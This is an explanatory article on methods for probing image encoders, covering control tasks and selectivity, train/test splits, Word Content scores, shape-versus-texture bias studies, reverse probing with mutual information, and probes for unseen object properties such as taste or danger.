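Hewitt and Liang designed a baseline for the probe's own ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. There were 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be a past-tense verb. No rule of grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then trained a new probe on the random tags and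 defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one did almost as well on the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

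Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

In an invented example with images, a researcher has 50 photographs of each of 200 animal species, half of which are dangerous. A linear probe trained to predict "dangerous" from 40 photographs of each species scores 92% on the remaining ten. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for each species to label all its photographs "yes" or "no", so every photograph of a rabbit might be labelled "yes" and every photograph of a cobra "no". A new probe trained on these labels scores 85%. Selectivity is 92 − 85 = 7 points.

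The control score is high because the encoder gives similar vectors to photographs of the same species. The probe therefore has only 200 clusters to sort, and with 768 numbers per vector it can find a boundary for almost any assignment of labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. Some studies also use the word for a simpler calculation, the probe's score minus the score from guessing. In the animal example that gives 92 − 50 = 42 points. This simpler calculation needs no second probe and doesn't measure memorisation, so the two kinds of selectivity can't be compared.

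Shuffling the labels photograph by photograph doesn't measure memorisation either. The test labels then have no connection with the training labels, so even a very powerful probe can only guess. Karki and colleagues ran controls with shuffled labels and found scores near chance. This helps to rule out errors in the procedure, but memorising random labels only helps a probe if they belong to something that recurs, such as a word or a species. Control tasks are therefore hard to design for properties of a whole image, just as Belinkov finds them hard to extend from words to sentences.

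*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control score depends on the encoder as well as the probe. In its experiments with language models, replacing the trained weights with random ones substantially lowered control scores. In the animal example, an encoder that distinguished species better would make the coin flips easier to learn, so it could have lower selectivity even if it recorded danger just as well. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing a probe than for ranking encoders.

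### Which examples to hold out

The coin-flip probe could reach 85% only because the same species appeared in training and testing. The real probe had the same advantage, so it could learn to label cobras "dangerous" and do the same for new photographs of cobras, even if the encoder represented nothing that dangerous animals have in common.

To test for that, the researcher has to hold out whole species. Suppose the probe trains on 160 species and is tested on photographs of the other 40. The control score falls to about 50%, because the training data contain no information about the coin flips for the new species. The real score also falls, say from 92% to 66%, even though the encoder, the probe and the photographs are the same as before. Only the 66% bears on whether the encoder represents danger in a way that carries over to other animals, since the 92% shows just that the probe can attach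 a label to species it has seen.

Even the lower figure, 66%, has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The probe tends to get all the photographs of a species right or all of them wrong, so the test has closer to 40 independent examples than 2,000. Repeating the test with other groups of species reduces the error. Close relatives in the training set can also raise the score, since a probe that has learned about leopards will probably be right about jaguars. Holding out whole families of animals is a stricter test.

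The right train/test split depends on the claim. Holding out images is enough to test whether an encoder registers grass in a photograph. For properties that belong to a kind of object, such as danger or a banana's usual colour, the researcher has to hold out kinds of object.

Changing the type of image can expose the same weakness. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) probed encoders for which parts of an image belong to an object and which to the background. Probes on early layers beat chance on natural images but not on images constructed to test whether the result would generalise, which suggests that they had relied on superficial cues. Karki and colleagues trained probes on photographs of objects and tested them on pictures of the objects' names, and vice versa. In the billion-parameter DINO and MAE encoders, probes could recognise both photographs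 and written words, but probes trained on one did not transfer to the other.

### What to look for in a reported probe score

- Which layer the vector came from, how the researchers combined the patches, and whether they chose these settings without looking at the test images.
- Whether the probe was linear, and how many weights it had compared with the number of different concepts in its training set.
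- What the same probe scores on an untrained encoder, or on a simple cue such as colour or size.
- If the study reports selectivity, whether the researchers subtracted the score of a probe retrained on random labels or only the score from guessing.
- Whether the test contained new images of familiar concepts or concepts that were absent from training, and how many.
- If the score is low, whether anyone tried the patch vectors, another layer or a non-linear probe before concluding that the information is missing.

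## Testing which visual words an encoder registers

The simplest test that uses visual words is Word Content, in which a separate linear probe for each word predicts whether that word occurs anywhere in the image. An encoder's score is the average AUC of these probes. The 2021 study by Basaj and colleagues used 100 words, and the extended study by Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used 50.

The four encoders were MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. Basaj and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the representations from each encoder's second-to-last layer. When examples with a word greatly outnumbered those without it, or the reverse, they repeated randomly chosen examples from the smaller group during training.

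Researchers still use the original language version, in which the probe names one of 1,000 words. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) runs it on the layers of language models and classes it as a surface task, because a probe can pass it without any information about the sentence's meaning. Basaj and colleagues argue that the image version does require semantic knowledge, since it involves recognising which concept a superpixel represents. This is plausible for a visual word made up of dogs' faces, but less convincing for one made up of grass, which a probe might detect from the amount of green in the picture.

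### The scores

| Encoder | Target accuracy | AUC with 100 words (2021) | AUC with 50 words (extended study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 0.606 | 0.790 | 0.793 |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| BYOL | 0.723 | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| SwAV | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.802 |

All four encoders are well above guessing, and Basaj and colleagues concluded that they contain strong semantic knowledge.

How much of this comes from training is unclear, because neither study gives scores for an untrained ResNet-50. In an experiment by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe on DINOv3 accounted for 91% of the variation in the quantity it was predicting, and a probe on the same network with random weights accounted for 66%. When they used a fixed penalty on the probe's large weights instead of tuning it carefully, the random network's score was only 33%, while the trained network's was still 88%. A badly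 tuned baseline can therefore make training look more important than it is. These percentages can't be converted into AUCs, but they show that an untrained network may account for a good part of a score like 0.80.

The labels, on the other hand, probably lower the scores. A word counts as present if it has just one superpixel in the picture, and that superpixel may cover only about an eightieth of the image, less than the area of one of the 49 grid positions that ResNet-50 averages into its output. A probe that misses such a small patch of fur or brickwork is marked wrong, though few people would mention the patch when describing the picture.

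The table also shows how much an encoder's score can depend on the vocabulary. Between the two studies SwAV's score rose by 0.041, while no other encoder's rose by more than 0.011. SwAV was clearly last in 2021, but with the new words it was level with BYOL, and MoCo was last. SwAV's target accuracy was the same in both studies, so the encoder had presumably not changed. Its low score in 2021 was probably due more to the 100 words used in that study than to a general gap in what it records.

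### Does the score go with target accuracy?

Basaj and colleagues claimed that the level of semantic knowledge doesn't correlate with target accuracy.

The usual measure of such a relationship is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where xᵢ is an encoder's target accuracy, yᵢ is its AUC, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is +1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. For the 2021 scores r is about −0.37, and for the extended study it is about +0.72. (These are new calculations from the published scores, not figures from either paper.) So the sign of the relationship flipped when the vocabulary changed.

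Neither correlation is much evidence of a relationship, because each comes from only four encoders. If accuracy and AUC were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation computed from four encoders would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and +1. There would be a 28% chance of a value at least as far from zero as +0.72, and a 63% chance of one at least as far from zero as −0.37. To pass the conventional 5% threshold, r would have to exceed 0.95 in absolute value. The standard 95% confidence interval around +0.72 runs from about −0.78 to +0.99, which covers most of the possible range.

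Removing a single encoder can also reverse the sign of the correlation. Removing SwAV changes the 2021 correlation from −0.37 to +0.84, and removing MoCo changes the later one from +0.72 to −0.70.

So the data don't support the claim that there is no correlation, or the claim that there is one. MoCo's low target accuracy may barely be reflected in its Word Content score because the two tasks need different amounts of detail. Naming the class often requires telling apart similar dog breeds, which is rarely necessary with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 words. Settling whether there is a correlation would take dozens of encoders, preferably including several that differ only in how long they were trained.

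### Patterns, or lines and forms?

Some words are much easier to detect than others. Basaj and colleagues compared the five words that the probes predicted best, on average across the encoders, with the five they predicted worst. In a user study, people perceived the best five as having distinct, non-uniform textures and the worst five as having more uniform ones. The researchers suggested that self-supervised encoders might be "pattern-biased". MoCo was better than the other encoders on non-uniform textures, while SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV were above average on uniform ones.

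In the extended study, the ratings based on Marr's theory led Oleszkiewicz and colleagues to a different conclusion, that the encoders favour lines and forms. The four encoders' AUCs ranged from 0.836 to 0.854 for form, meaning solid shape, and from 0.785 to 0.804 for texture, so the worst score for form was higher than the best score for texture.

The two readings may conflict less than they seem to. The first rests on ten words picked for their extreme scores, and the second on the 20 words that volunteers had rated, which came from a different vocabulary. A car's radiator grille has both a distinct, non-uniform texture and strong lines. If the 2021 volunteers had been offered Marr's six features, they might have described their favourites as the later group did.

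Another possible explanation is that words with a distinctive form score higher because they are tied to particular objects, rather than because of their form. A wheel nearly always comes with a vehicle, so an encoder that separates vehicles from animals gives a probe most of what it needs to predict "wheel". Grass appears behind dogs, cattle, tractors and churches, so the main subject is a weaker clue. Comparing pictures of the same class that the word does and doesn't describe would help to separate the two explanations.

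In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested eight self-supervised networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most of the networks classified these images mainly by texture. SimCLR relied on texture less, with 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions following it, about the same as Inception-V3 (60.7%), a network trained on labels. A preference for patterned textures does not seem to be the opposite of this result, although Basaj and colleagues presented their pattern bias that way.

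*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) tested BYOL and SwAV, which Geirhos and colleagues did not, along with a newer version of MoCo. It found all three heavily biased towards texture. MoCo and BYOL were somewhat less biased towards texture than a network trained on labels, but SwAV was not.

The tests measure different things, so the later finding about form need not be a contradiction, though it looks more like one. A cue-conflict image tests whether a classifier follows shape or texture when the two disagree. Word Content measures what a probe can recover, whether or not any classifier would use it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already measured both in the same networks. When AlexNet, an early convolutional network, correctly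 named either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image, it chose the shape only 37.5% of the time. Yet linear probes on its last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the images and the texture in 65.6%, where guessing among the 16 classes would give 6.25%. Shape was therefore easier to recover from that layer than texture, even though the network mostly classified by texture.

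For ResNet-50, the design used in the Word Content studies, texture instead scored higher than shape, at 80.9% against 66.2%. Hermann and colleagues took these readings just before the network averages its grid into one vector, and the shape score fell after the averaging. Word Content probes use the averaged vector, so they may miss some of the encoder's information about shape. Hermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained on labels classified images by shape 21.9% of the time, compared with 37.0% for SimCLR, which trains without labels. When they trained on labels with SimCLR's altered views, the rate rose from 21.9% to 40.4%. The colour changes and blurring in those views seem to matter more here than the absence of labels.

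### The texture result has weakened since

Later studies found faults in the cue-conflict images. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model tested relied more on shape as the texture in the background became fainter. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for the texture.

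Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
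|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training on labels | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training on labels | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. That fits the Word Content result quite well, because a superpixel is usually a small part of an object, so its "form" is local. But the shuffling leaves artificial edges between the pieces, and these may cause errors in addition to those caused by the missing shapes.

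Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise the cues. Volunteers showed little agreement about which textures the cue-conflict images contained, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then built a new set of images that show either a clear shape, such as an hourglass, or a clear texture, such as the surface of a strawberry, and measured how high a network ranked the right answer among all its classes.

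On these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels had a texture score of 0.49, where 0.5 means no bias towards shape or texture. Its score on the cue-conflict images was 0.77. Three self-supervised networks, including SimCLR v2, were more biased towards shape, as were all the versions of the newer encoders DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) that Kim, Lee and colleagues tested. Within both of these families, encoders with higher target accuracy were more sensitive to both shape and texture, so greater sensitivity to one doesn't require less sensitivity to the other.

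The newer evidence therefore fits the 2021 extension better than it fits the original claim of a pattern bias. It can't confirm the extension's ranking of features, because it comes from classification decisions rather than probes for visual words.

### Whether shared words bring pictures together

Word Content treats each picture separately. The extended study added a test for pairs, Mutual Word Content, which examines how sharing a word relates to the distance between two pictures' representations. A word "attracts" if the representations of pictures that share it tend to be close together.

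Oleszkiewicz and colleagues measured this with an attraction coefficient, defined for each word as the slope of a line relating the probe's AUC to the distance between the two representations. They reported that 45 of the 50 words draw representations together.

The published table marks positive coefficients as attraction, but by the written definition, attraction should give a negative coefficient. Suppose the AUC for some word is 0.85 for pairs that lie close together and 0.75 for pairs one unit further apart. The AUC drops with distance, as expected of a word that attracts, and the slope is −0.10. Perhaps the researchers reversed the sign, or measured closeness instead of distance. Anyone reusing the coefficient should check the calculation first.

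Attraction is still the more plausible interpretation for most words. Pictures that share a word often show the same kind of thing, and these encoders tend to place such pictures near each other. But that also makes the result less informative. Two photographs of wolves would probably have similar representations even if the encoder recorded nothing about fur itself, and we would attribute their similarity to the word "fur". Removing a word's information from the representations, as *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance* does, shows more directly what the word contributes.

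### Similar tests on newer encoders

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of Word Content or Mutual Word Content on a current encoder such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The closest studies do not use visual words. *Pixology* (2024) cites the 2021 paper but applies the original language tests to a language model that reads text as images. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) compares many encoders trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50s, on tasks such as estimating depth.

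The letter probes that Karki and colleagues trained on vision transformers are the closest in design to Word Content. Each of the 26 yes-or-no classifiers predicts whether a particular letter appears anywhere in a picture of a written word. The labels are certain and don't have to come from a second network. Karki and colleagues treat letters as surface information and test meaning with separate probes, such as one that distinguishes concrete words from abstract ones of matching length. Word Content doesn't separate surface information from meaning, so its average includes both patches of grass and dogs' faces.

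*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) covers the newer encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and three generations of DINO. It trains one linear probe per concept, mostly on computer-made images whose contents are known exactly, and tests the probes on combinations of concepts that did not appear together in the training images. A probe that had learned to predict wheels from the presence of a car would do badly if the new images showed wheels on something else.

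## Predicting clusters of images from concepts

In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) reversed the direction of the probes described so far, which predict a label from a representation. Their method, reverse probing, sorts images into clusters by their representations, then trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from a list of the concepts in it. If the model predicts well, the encoder groups images in a way that people could describe.

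A study that trains an ordinary probe for each of hundreds of labels ends up with hundreds of scores, and a plain average ignores that some labels are harder to predict than others. Separate probes for "red" and "apple" also don't test for red apples, and most combinations are too rare to train a probe for each.

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) had earlier tested whether people could learn and describe a network's groupings from examples. Using a linear model instead of people then made it practical to compare about 30 encoders.

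### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a share p_k of the images falls in cluster k, the entropy of the cluster assignment is

H(cluster) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

measured in bits. Four equally large clusters give 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which cluster an image is in. A thousand equal clusters give almost 10 bits.

H(cluster | concepts) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone knows an image's concepts. The mutual information is the difference:

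I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts).

The first term can be computed by counting, but the second would require the true probability of each cluster for every possible list of concepts, and most lists are far too rare to estimate this. Laina and colleagues instead used the linear model's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q over held-out images, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct cluster. Apart from sampling error, cross-entropy can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor model can make the estimated mutual information too low but not too high. For instance, if there are four equally large clusters and the model always gives the correct one a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.32 bits and the estimate is 2 − 0.32 = 1.68 bits.

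The number of clusters, K, has to be the same for every encoder because it limits the score. The maximum score is 2 bits with four clusters and nearly 10 bits with 1,000. Laina and colleagues confirmed that the estimate rises steadily with K.

### Red squares and blue circles

The paper illustrates the method with pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers per picture, and a quarter of the pictures lie near each of these points:

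| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 1 | 1 |
| Blue squares | −1 | 1 |
| Blue circles | 1 | −1 |
| Red circles | −1 | −1 |

The second number gives the shape, so a linear probe for shape is right 100% of the time. A picture is red when both numbers have the same sign, which is the arrangement that defeated the dog probe earlier. Logistic regression does best here with weights of zero, so it can only guess the colour, and it scores 50%. (A line that cut off one corner would get three of the four groups right, but logistic regression minimises its loss rather than its count of errors.)

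K-means with K = 4 finds the four groups, and H(cluster) is 2 bits. Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 2 bits.

A linear model is enough to predict an image's cluster from its concepts. Suppose colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is +1 for square and −1 for circle. The model can score "red square" as 5 × (colour + shape), "red circle" as 5 × (colour − shape), and so on. A red square then gets scores of 10, 0, 0 and −10 for the four clusters, and converting these to probabilities gives the correct cluster a probability above 99.9%.

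This encoder has a group for red squares but no single direction for "red". Something similar happens in real encoders. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 encoders, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3, on ten changes such as "clean" to "dirty". For "two" to "three", they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-made spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and measured whether the differences between the paired images' vectors pointed the same way.

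Across all ten changes, the differences shared a detectable direction in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, but a direction found in one kind carried over detectably to another in only 52.2% of tests. For the change from "two" to "three", the direction failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairs of image kinds for a vision transformer trained on labels, and in none for a CLIP encoder. Many encoders therefore seem to represent three fingers and the digit 3 without much of a shared representation of "three".

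Reverse probing gives the full score in both cases, which is an advantage when testing whether the groups make sense. An ordinary probe trained on fingers and tested on digits is more informative about whether an encoder has a reusable concept of "three".

### Classifiers that do the labelling

Laina and colleagues used existing classifiers to label the objects, scenes and materials in ImageNet photographs, since nobody has labelled them all by hand. Each of these "experts" had learned one kind of concept, mostly from a collection labelled by people.

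| Group | What the experts label | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | People, animals, furniture and other things | 691 |
| Scenes | Types of place, and attributes such as "enclosed" | 467 |
| Materials | Wood, brick, and backgrounds such as sky or snow | 114 |
| Textures | Patterns such as "striped", and 11 colours | 58 |
| Other | Presence of text, sentiment, photographic style | 13 |

The linear model receives all these labels as one list of yes-or-no values, together with ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. It doesn't receive the positions of objects, even from experts that locate them.

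The expert labels overlap with the ImageNet classes but don't replace them. A linear model given only the expert labels predicted the correct class 46.8% of the time.

### The scores in 2022

Laina and colleagues clustered the ImageNet training images with K = 1,000, repeated this five times for each encoder, and averaged the results. They normalised the scores to run from 0 to 100. The table shows selected results, with target accuracy in per cent.

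| Encoder | Target accuracy | Reverse probing |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1, ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained on labels, ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Trained on labels, vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

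Vision transformers scored well above ResNet-50s, by more than their target accuracy would suggest. Among the ResNet-50s, Laina and colleagues found a strong correlation between target accuracy and how often the reverse probe picked the right cluster. This relationship is clearer than the one for Word Content and is based on many more encoders.

But most of this correlation comes from the difference between weak encoders and good ones. Among the eleven self-supervised ResNet-50 versions with a target accuracy of at least 73%, the correlation with the normalised score is about −0.19 (a new calculation from the published figures), which isn't evidence of a relationship in either direction. Training SwAV for 800 passes through the images instead of 200 raised its target accuracy from 73.9% to 75.3%, while its reverse probing score fell from 69.2 to 68.8.

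The label-trained networks lead partly because the test favours them. The list of concepts includes the classes they learned, the images are the ones they trained on, and K equals the number of classes. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared clusters with human labels on 26 image collections. On ImageNet and similar collections, self-supervised encoders other than MAE trailed label-trained ones by an average of 9.8 points, but they were 4.1 points ahead on very different images, such as satellite pictures and tumour tissue under a microscope. The scores of 83.2 and 71.5 measure how well each encoder's clusters match descriptions of ImageNet photographs, and the order could change on other images.

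### More categories, less texture

Laina and colleagues first gave the linear model only the ImageNet classes, then added one group of expert labels at a time to see which concepts mattered.

| Encoder | ImageNet classes only | + objects | + scenes | + materials | + textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

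The better encoders' clusters matched the ImageNet classes more closely, although none of these encoders had been trained on the class labels. For these encoders, scenes, materials and textures explained less of what the classes did not explain.

The negative figure for MoCo v3 reflects imperfect training of the linear model, because extra labels can't in principle make a cluster harder to predict. So differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

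A small gain also doesn't show that an encoder has discarded texture. Once the model has "zebra" as an input, adding "striped" doesn't improve its predictions, however well the encoder records stripes. The result is about what separates the clusters, and evidence from artificial images supports it. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) introduced computer-made scenes in which texture, shape, colour and number vary independently. Lowe and colleagues cite its finding that k-means clusters of self-supervised features tend to follow shape.

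The extra labels help distinguish similar clusters. Two MoCo v2 clusters matched the ImageNet class "French horn" and could be separated only after object labels such as "person" were added. Scene labels separated volcanoes from other mountains. Other encoders' clusters also split single classes by context, for example separating flying birds from perched ones, or the inside of a building from the outside.

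### What can distort the score

The number of clusters, K, affects the encoders' scores more than their ranking. Laina and colleagues found mostly the same order from 1,000 to 3,000 clusters, though BYOL caught up with the leaders as K grew and PCL v2 fell behind.

Normalising doesn't remove the dependence on K. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) considers the case where every item has its own cluster. This grouping is useless, but its normalised mutual information with any set of labels is above zero unless all the labels are the same. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) showed that biases of this kind can change which method of finding groups in networks looks best. A common remedy, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.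 Laina and colleagues also reported this measure, which lowered the scores to 44.4 for MoCo v1, 64.5 for MoCo v3 and 78.8 for the label-trained ResNet-50 but left the three in the same order.

K-means may favour encoders trained by clustering, and these tended to score higher than others with similar target accuracy. Laina and colleagues counter that MoCo v3, one of the two best ResNet-50s, was trained with contrastive learning, and that the clustering-based methods use algorithms other than k-means or a different number of clusters.

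Random errors by the experts lower the score by making clusters harder to predict, but errors that an expert shares with the encoder under test could raise it. Several experts are themselves ResNet-50s, and if one of them and the encoder both confuse gravel with knitwear, the wrong label will predict the cluster well. Laina and colleagues expect the experts' errors to be small compared with the other noise in the data.

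They also applied their trained models, without the ImageNet classes, to ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places. For SwAV, the share of images assigned to the right cluster fell from 45.7% to 17.7%. Either the experts mislabelled the unusual photographs or the links between concepts and clusters didn't carry over to ObjectNet, and the test can't show which.

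Concepts missing from the list are probably the most serious problem. If the labels in the earlier example recorded shape but not colour, one bit of uncertainty would remain, and the same encoder would score 1 bit instead of 2. Lowe and colleagues found a real case in photographs of house numbers. The clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves, which is a sensible grouping but not the one in the labels. A low score can therefore mean either that the clusters are meaningless or that the list lacks the right concept.

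### Newer encoders

Reverse probing scores for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 do not seem to exist. The project's code page, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, still listed the code, models and data as "coming soon" in November 2025, which probably made such scores harder to produce.

Applying the method to newer encoders would need a longer list of concepts. In 2022, a single label for the presence of text made little difference. But *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) finds that CLIP groups pictures by the kind of object and by the words written in them, while DINO groups them more by visual similarity. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), CLIP grouped ImageNet photographs by the text labels overlaid on them rather than by what the photographs showed. A yes-or-no label for text couldn't explain clusters that depend on which word is written.

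Comparing clusters with a single set of labels is easier, and it shows large differences between encoders. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), measures of agreement such as adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect, reached about 0.96 for DINOv3, 0.90 for DINOv2 and 0.68 for SigLIP. SigLIP's clusters may be based on something other than the animal, so the lower score doesn't make them less meaningful.

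*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, to break the patch vectors of six vision transformers into thousands of features. Participants saw pictures in which a feature was active and clicked where they expected to find it in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, a label-trained encoder scored 86, compared with 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71.0 for DINOv2, all of the same size.

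The label-trained network scored highest, as it did in 2022, this time without a list of ImageNet classes to favour it. But the scores no longer rose with target accuracy. The rank correlation was −0.48 across the six encoders, too few to distinguish it from zero. The 2022 correlation may be partly due to the ImageNet classes in the concept list, because they meant that reverse probing used the same categories as target accuracy. The 2022 study also measured clusters of whole images, while the later one measured features of patches. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that even established measures designed for sparse autoencoders did not correlate with one another.

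## Testing for object properties the picture does not show

The tests described so far cover features a viewer can see in an image, such as fur, wheels or stripes. People also know that plums taste sweet, that dynamite is dangerous and that the banana in a black-and-white film is yellow, though the picture shows none of this. An encoder learns from pixels, sometimes with captions, so it isn't obvious that its representations would separate sweet things from other things.

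Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tested hundreds of such properties. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, tested only an object's usual colour, after removing the colour from the pictures.

### What people list and what GPT-4o added

Psychologists collect "semantic norms" by asking many people to list the properties of an object. For a rose, the list might include "is red", "smells sweet" and "is a flower". Oneata and colleagues started from norms that Ken McRae and others published in 2005, covering 541 concepts and 2,524 properties. They dropped properties that applied to fewer than five concepts and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army". This left 278 properties, which they call attributes.

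People write down only what comes to mind, so the norms have gaps. For example, the norms list "has teeth" for tigers but not for cats, so a probe that correctly predicted teeth for a cat would be marked wrong. To fill the gaps, Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether each attribute was a common trait of each of the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS, a collection of photographs for research on perception. This took more than 515,000 questions and cost $127.64. The number of objects labelled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, and the number labelled as dangerous rose from 121 to 299.

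For ten of the attributes, GPT-4o confirmed 94% to 100% of the properties that people had listed in the original norms. This shows that it rarely misses a property, but the comparison doesn't measure how often it wrongly adds one, and GPT-4o added most of the objects that now count as tasting good. Some cases are arguable, such as whether a corkscrew is dangerous.

### One vector per kind of object

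Oneata and colleagues ran photographs of each kind of object through a frozen encoder. They averaged the last layer's vectors over all positions in each image and then over all photographs of that kind of object, which gave one vector for "plum", one for "dynamite" and so on. Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single photograph, which is suitable here because the properties being tested belong to the kind of object.

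They then trained a separate linear probe for each attribute on four fifths of the objects and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten different splits. They might train a probe for "tastes sweet" on raisins and cakes and test it on plums, so memorising the training objects would not be enough.

Most attributes are rare, so the study scores each probe with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right. Recall, R, is the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

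F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The study takes the probe's F1 score and subtracts the score expected from randomly guessing "yes" as often as the attribute occurs, which is about 11 points on average. It calls the difference selectivity, using the term in the simpler sense that involves no control task.

The second set of labels comes from the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and others, who asked people to rate how strongly they associate a word with each of 65 kinds of experience, such as brightness, pain or fear. Of the rated concepts, 155 are also in THINGS. For these, linear regression predicted the average rating on a seven-level scale. The score is the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

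| Representation | Learned from | F1 selectivity | Error on Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with random weights | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| Max ViT | 1,000 image classes | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| ViT-MAE | images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Max ViT | about 21,000 image classes | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Swin-V2 | probably image classes | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
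| SigLIP | images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| GloVe (word vectors) | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Gemma (language model) | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |

The trained SigLIP scores about 35 points higher than its untrained copy, which is much clearer evidence that training matters than the Word Content studies could provide.

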